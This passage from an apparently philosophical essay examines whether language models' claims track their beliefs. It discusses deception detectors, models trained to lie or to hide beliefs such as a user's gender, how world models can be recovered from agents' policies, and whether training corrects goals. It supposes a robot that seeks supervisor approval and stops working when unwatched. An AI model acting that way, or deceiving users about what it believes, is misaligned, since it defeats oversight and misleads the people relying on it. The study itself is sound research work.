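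They measure this indifference as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's claims and its measured beliefs. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the other two false, its score is about 0.01. If it claims that the first and third are true and the others false, its score is about 0.86. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score about 0.01, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

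Hofweber and colleagues suggested that human feedback could make truth a standard for a model's internal states. The shop experiment shows that this depends on what the feedback rewards. Even raters who try to reward truth can reward only what seems true to them, so they may reward popular misconceptions.

However, the experiment measures beliefs through the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and those answers are outputs too, just like its product recommendations. Training may have changed how the model recommends products and left how it answers multiple-choice questions mostly as it was. To say that the model believes one thing and claims another, we need a reason to treat its multiple-choice answers as the better guide to what it believes.

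### Belief, reflex and role-play

It is hard to attribute beliefs to a language model from its outputs, because the same output can have very different causes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play. The dog may be deceiving its owner about needing to go out, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be following a learned reflex without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to act as a liar may be playing a role, and some instructions seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see which explanation fits, such as by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. They add that for current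 models, in the worst case, there may be no fact about which explanation is right.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might produce the sentence without any sense that it is asserting something false. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

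They therefore trained new models whose hidden beliefs would also affect other tasks. One was trained to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it chose the feminine form, and in the reasoning it wrote before answering, it gave the user's gender as the reason. A belief about the user explains the translation, the reasoning and the denial, whereas a reflex of denying knowledge wouldn't explain the translation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test using numbers. If a model acts as though it believes something to a certain degree, a single number for that degree should predict its answers to many different questions reasonably well.

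Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is partly circular. To show that a model is hiding a belief, they have to find a setting in which it reveals that belief, so they can't verify beliefs it hides in every setting. Philosophers who attribute beliefs to Paul face the same limit, and they also can't read his reasoning.

### Recovering goals and beliefs from a policy

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that one policy fits many pairings of goals and reasoning. For example, an imaginary warehouse robot always takes the left corridor, where 90 percent of packages reach their destination, and never the right, where 20 percent do. The robot could be trying to deliver packages and choosing well, or trying to lose them and choosing badly.

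| Goal | Way of reasoning | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver packages | Choose the highest value | 0.9 | 0.2 | Left |
| Lose packages | Choose the lowest value | 0.1 | 0.8 | Left |
| None | Always go left | – | – | Left |

The second robot is completely irrational, because it always does what is worst for its own goal, but nobody could tell it from the first by watching, however many corridors the warehouse has. Preferring the simplest explanation may not help, since the second differs from the first only in having its goal and its reasoning reversed, and the third needs no goal. The relabeled Paul had the same reasoning as the ordinary Paul but different beliefs and desires, whereas the first two robots have the same beliefs but different goals and reasoning. Behavior alone therefore doesn't determine a system's beliefs, desires or reasoning.

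*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we know an agent's goals and policy, we can work out its world model, meaning its estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers instead assume a world model and use the agent's policy to infer its goal.

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how often the agent expects it to work. We tell the agent to pull the lever 50 times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The agent must first press one of two buttons to show which goal it is pursuing. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it picks "more than k" for every k up to 34 and "at most k" from 35 on, its policy reflects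 a probability of about 35/50, or 0.7.

For an action that leads to a certain result with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of successive steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability p is 0.5 and δ is 0, the maximum error is 0.71 for goals of two steps, 0.10 for 51 steps and 0.01 for 5,001 steps. With δ at 0.5, the error at 51 steps could be up to 0.14. The error can be larger relative to p when events are rare. If p is 0.01, an agent with no failures at 51 steps could still be wrong by about 0.02, twice the true probability.

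The proof requires a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must see the whole state and follow a fixed policy without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state and to agents whose policies include randomness.

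The result also has an important exception for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent's policy may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, even if the agent always makes the best choice. It needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work now, but not whether the chances are 90 and 20 percent or 51 and 50. A frog that flicks its tongue at a passing fly may be such an agent. An animal that has to carry out long plans for many different purposes needs more information than this.

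Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent at the goals we give it, but not that it is rational. The competence assumption excludes the robot that pursues its goals in the worst possible way, which is why their theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They show only that the agent's policy contains information about how its world works. An observer can extract a model from the policy, but the agent may not store that information as a set of beliefs, so the model could fail the condition of use. Plantinga could accept the theorem and say that it concerns indicators rather than beliefs. But the theorem rules out one possibility he might have wanted to keep open, that a creature could succeed at many long and varied tasks while nothing in its behavior reflected how its world works.

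### Whether reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has claimed that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. If the warehouse robot wrongly expects packages to get through the right-hand corridor, it will see them fail to arrive. If it wants packages to get lost and they do, nothing will show it that it has made a mistake. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports this asymmetry. Competent agents in the same world must have roughly the same information about how that world works, because the information is useful for nearly every goal, but the theorem does not limit their goals in the same way.

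The asymmetry between beliefs and desires doesn't hold for training itself. A robot that takes the wrong corridor gets a low score whether it was misinformed or wanted to lose the package, and training then changes whatever led to the choice. Natural selection also acts on both desires and beliefs. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for what a system learns from its own experience. Experience corrected the relabeled Paul's beliefs about tigers but not his desire to be eaten, which only selection could act against.

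Training can correct a goal only if the goal affects behavior during training. Suppose one robot's goal is to deliver packages and another's is to get its supervisor's approval. If the supervisor watches every delivery, the two robots behave identically and receive the same scores. When the supervisor leaves, the second robot may stop working, and it will observe nothing that shows its goal is wrong. A false belief, such as that the left corridor is never blocked, can also survive training, but the robot will discover that mistake the first time it finds a box in its way.

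Experience can permanently correct a system's mistakes only if the system retains what it learns. After training a language model, engineers usually keep its adjustable values fixed while people use it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model can take in new information during a conversation but keeps none of it for the next one. If a user corrects its mistake about goldfish, it may make the same mistake with the next user.

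The shop experiment fits Yudkowsky's claim fairly well, because training to satisfy customers changed what the model told them more than it changed its measured beliefs. Knowing which products have a feature is useful both for informing a customer and for misleading one.

But reality corrects a belief only if the belief leads to an expectation that can fail. In pre-training, only a model's predictions about text can fail, and the misconception about goldfish often predicts text correctly. In training on human feedback, raters decide what counts as a mistake. They can check an answer about a product against its description, but they have no such check for an answer about whether God exists. Training would favor naturalist answers if most raters were naturalists and theist answers if most were theists, whichever view was true.
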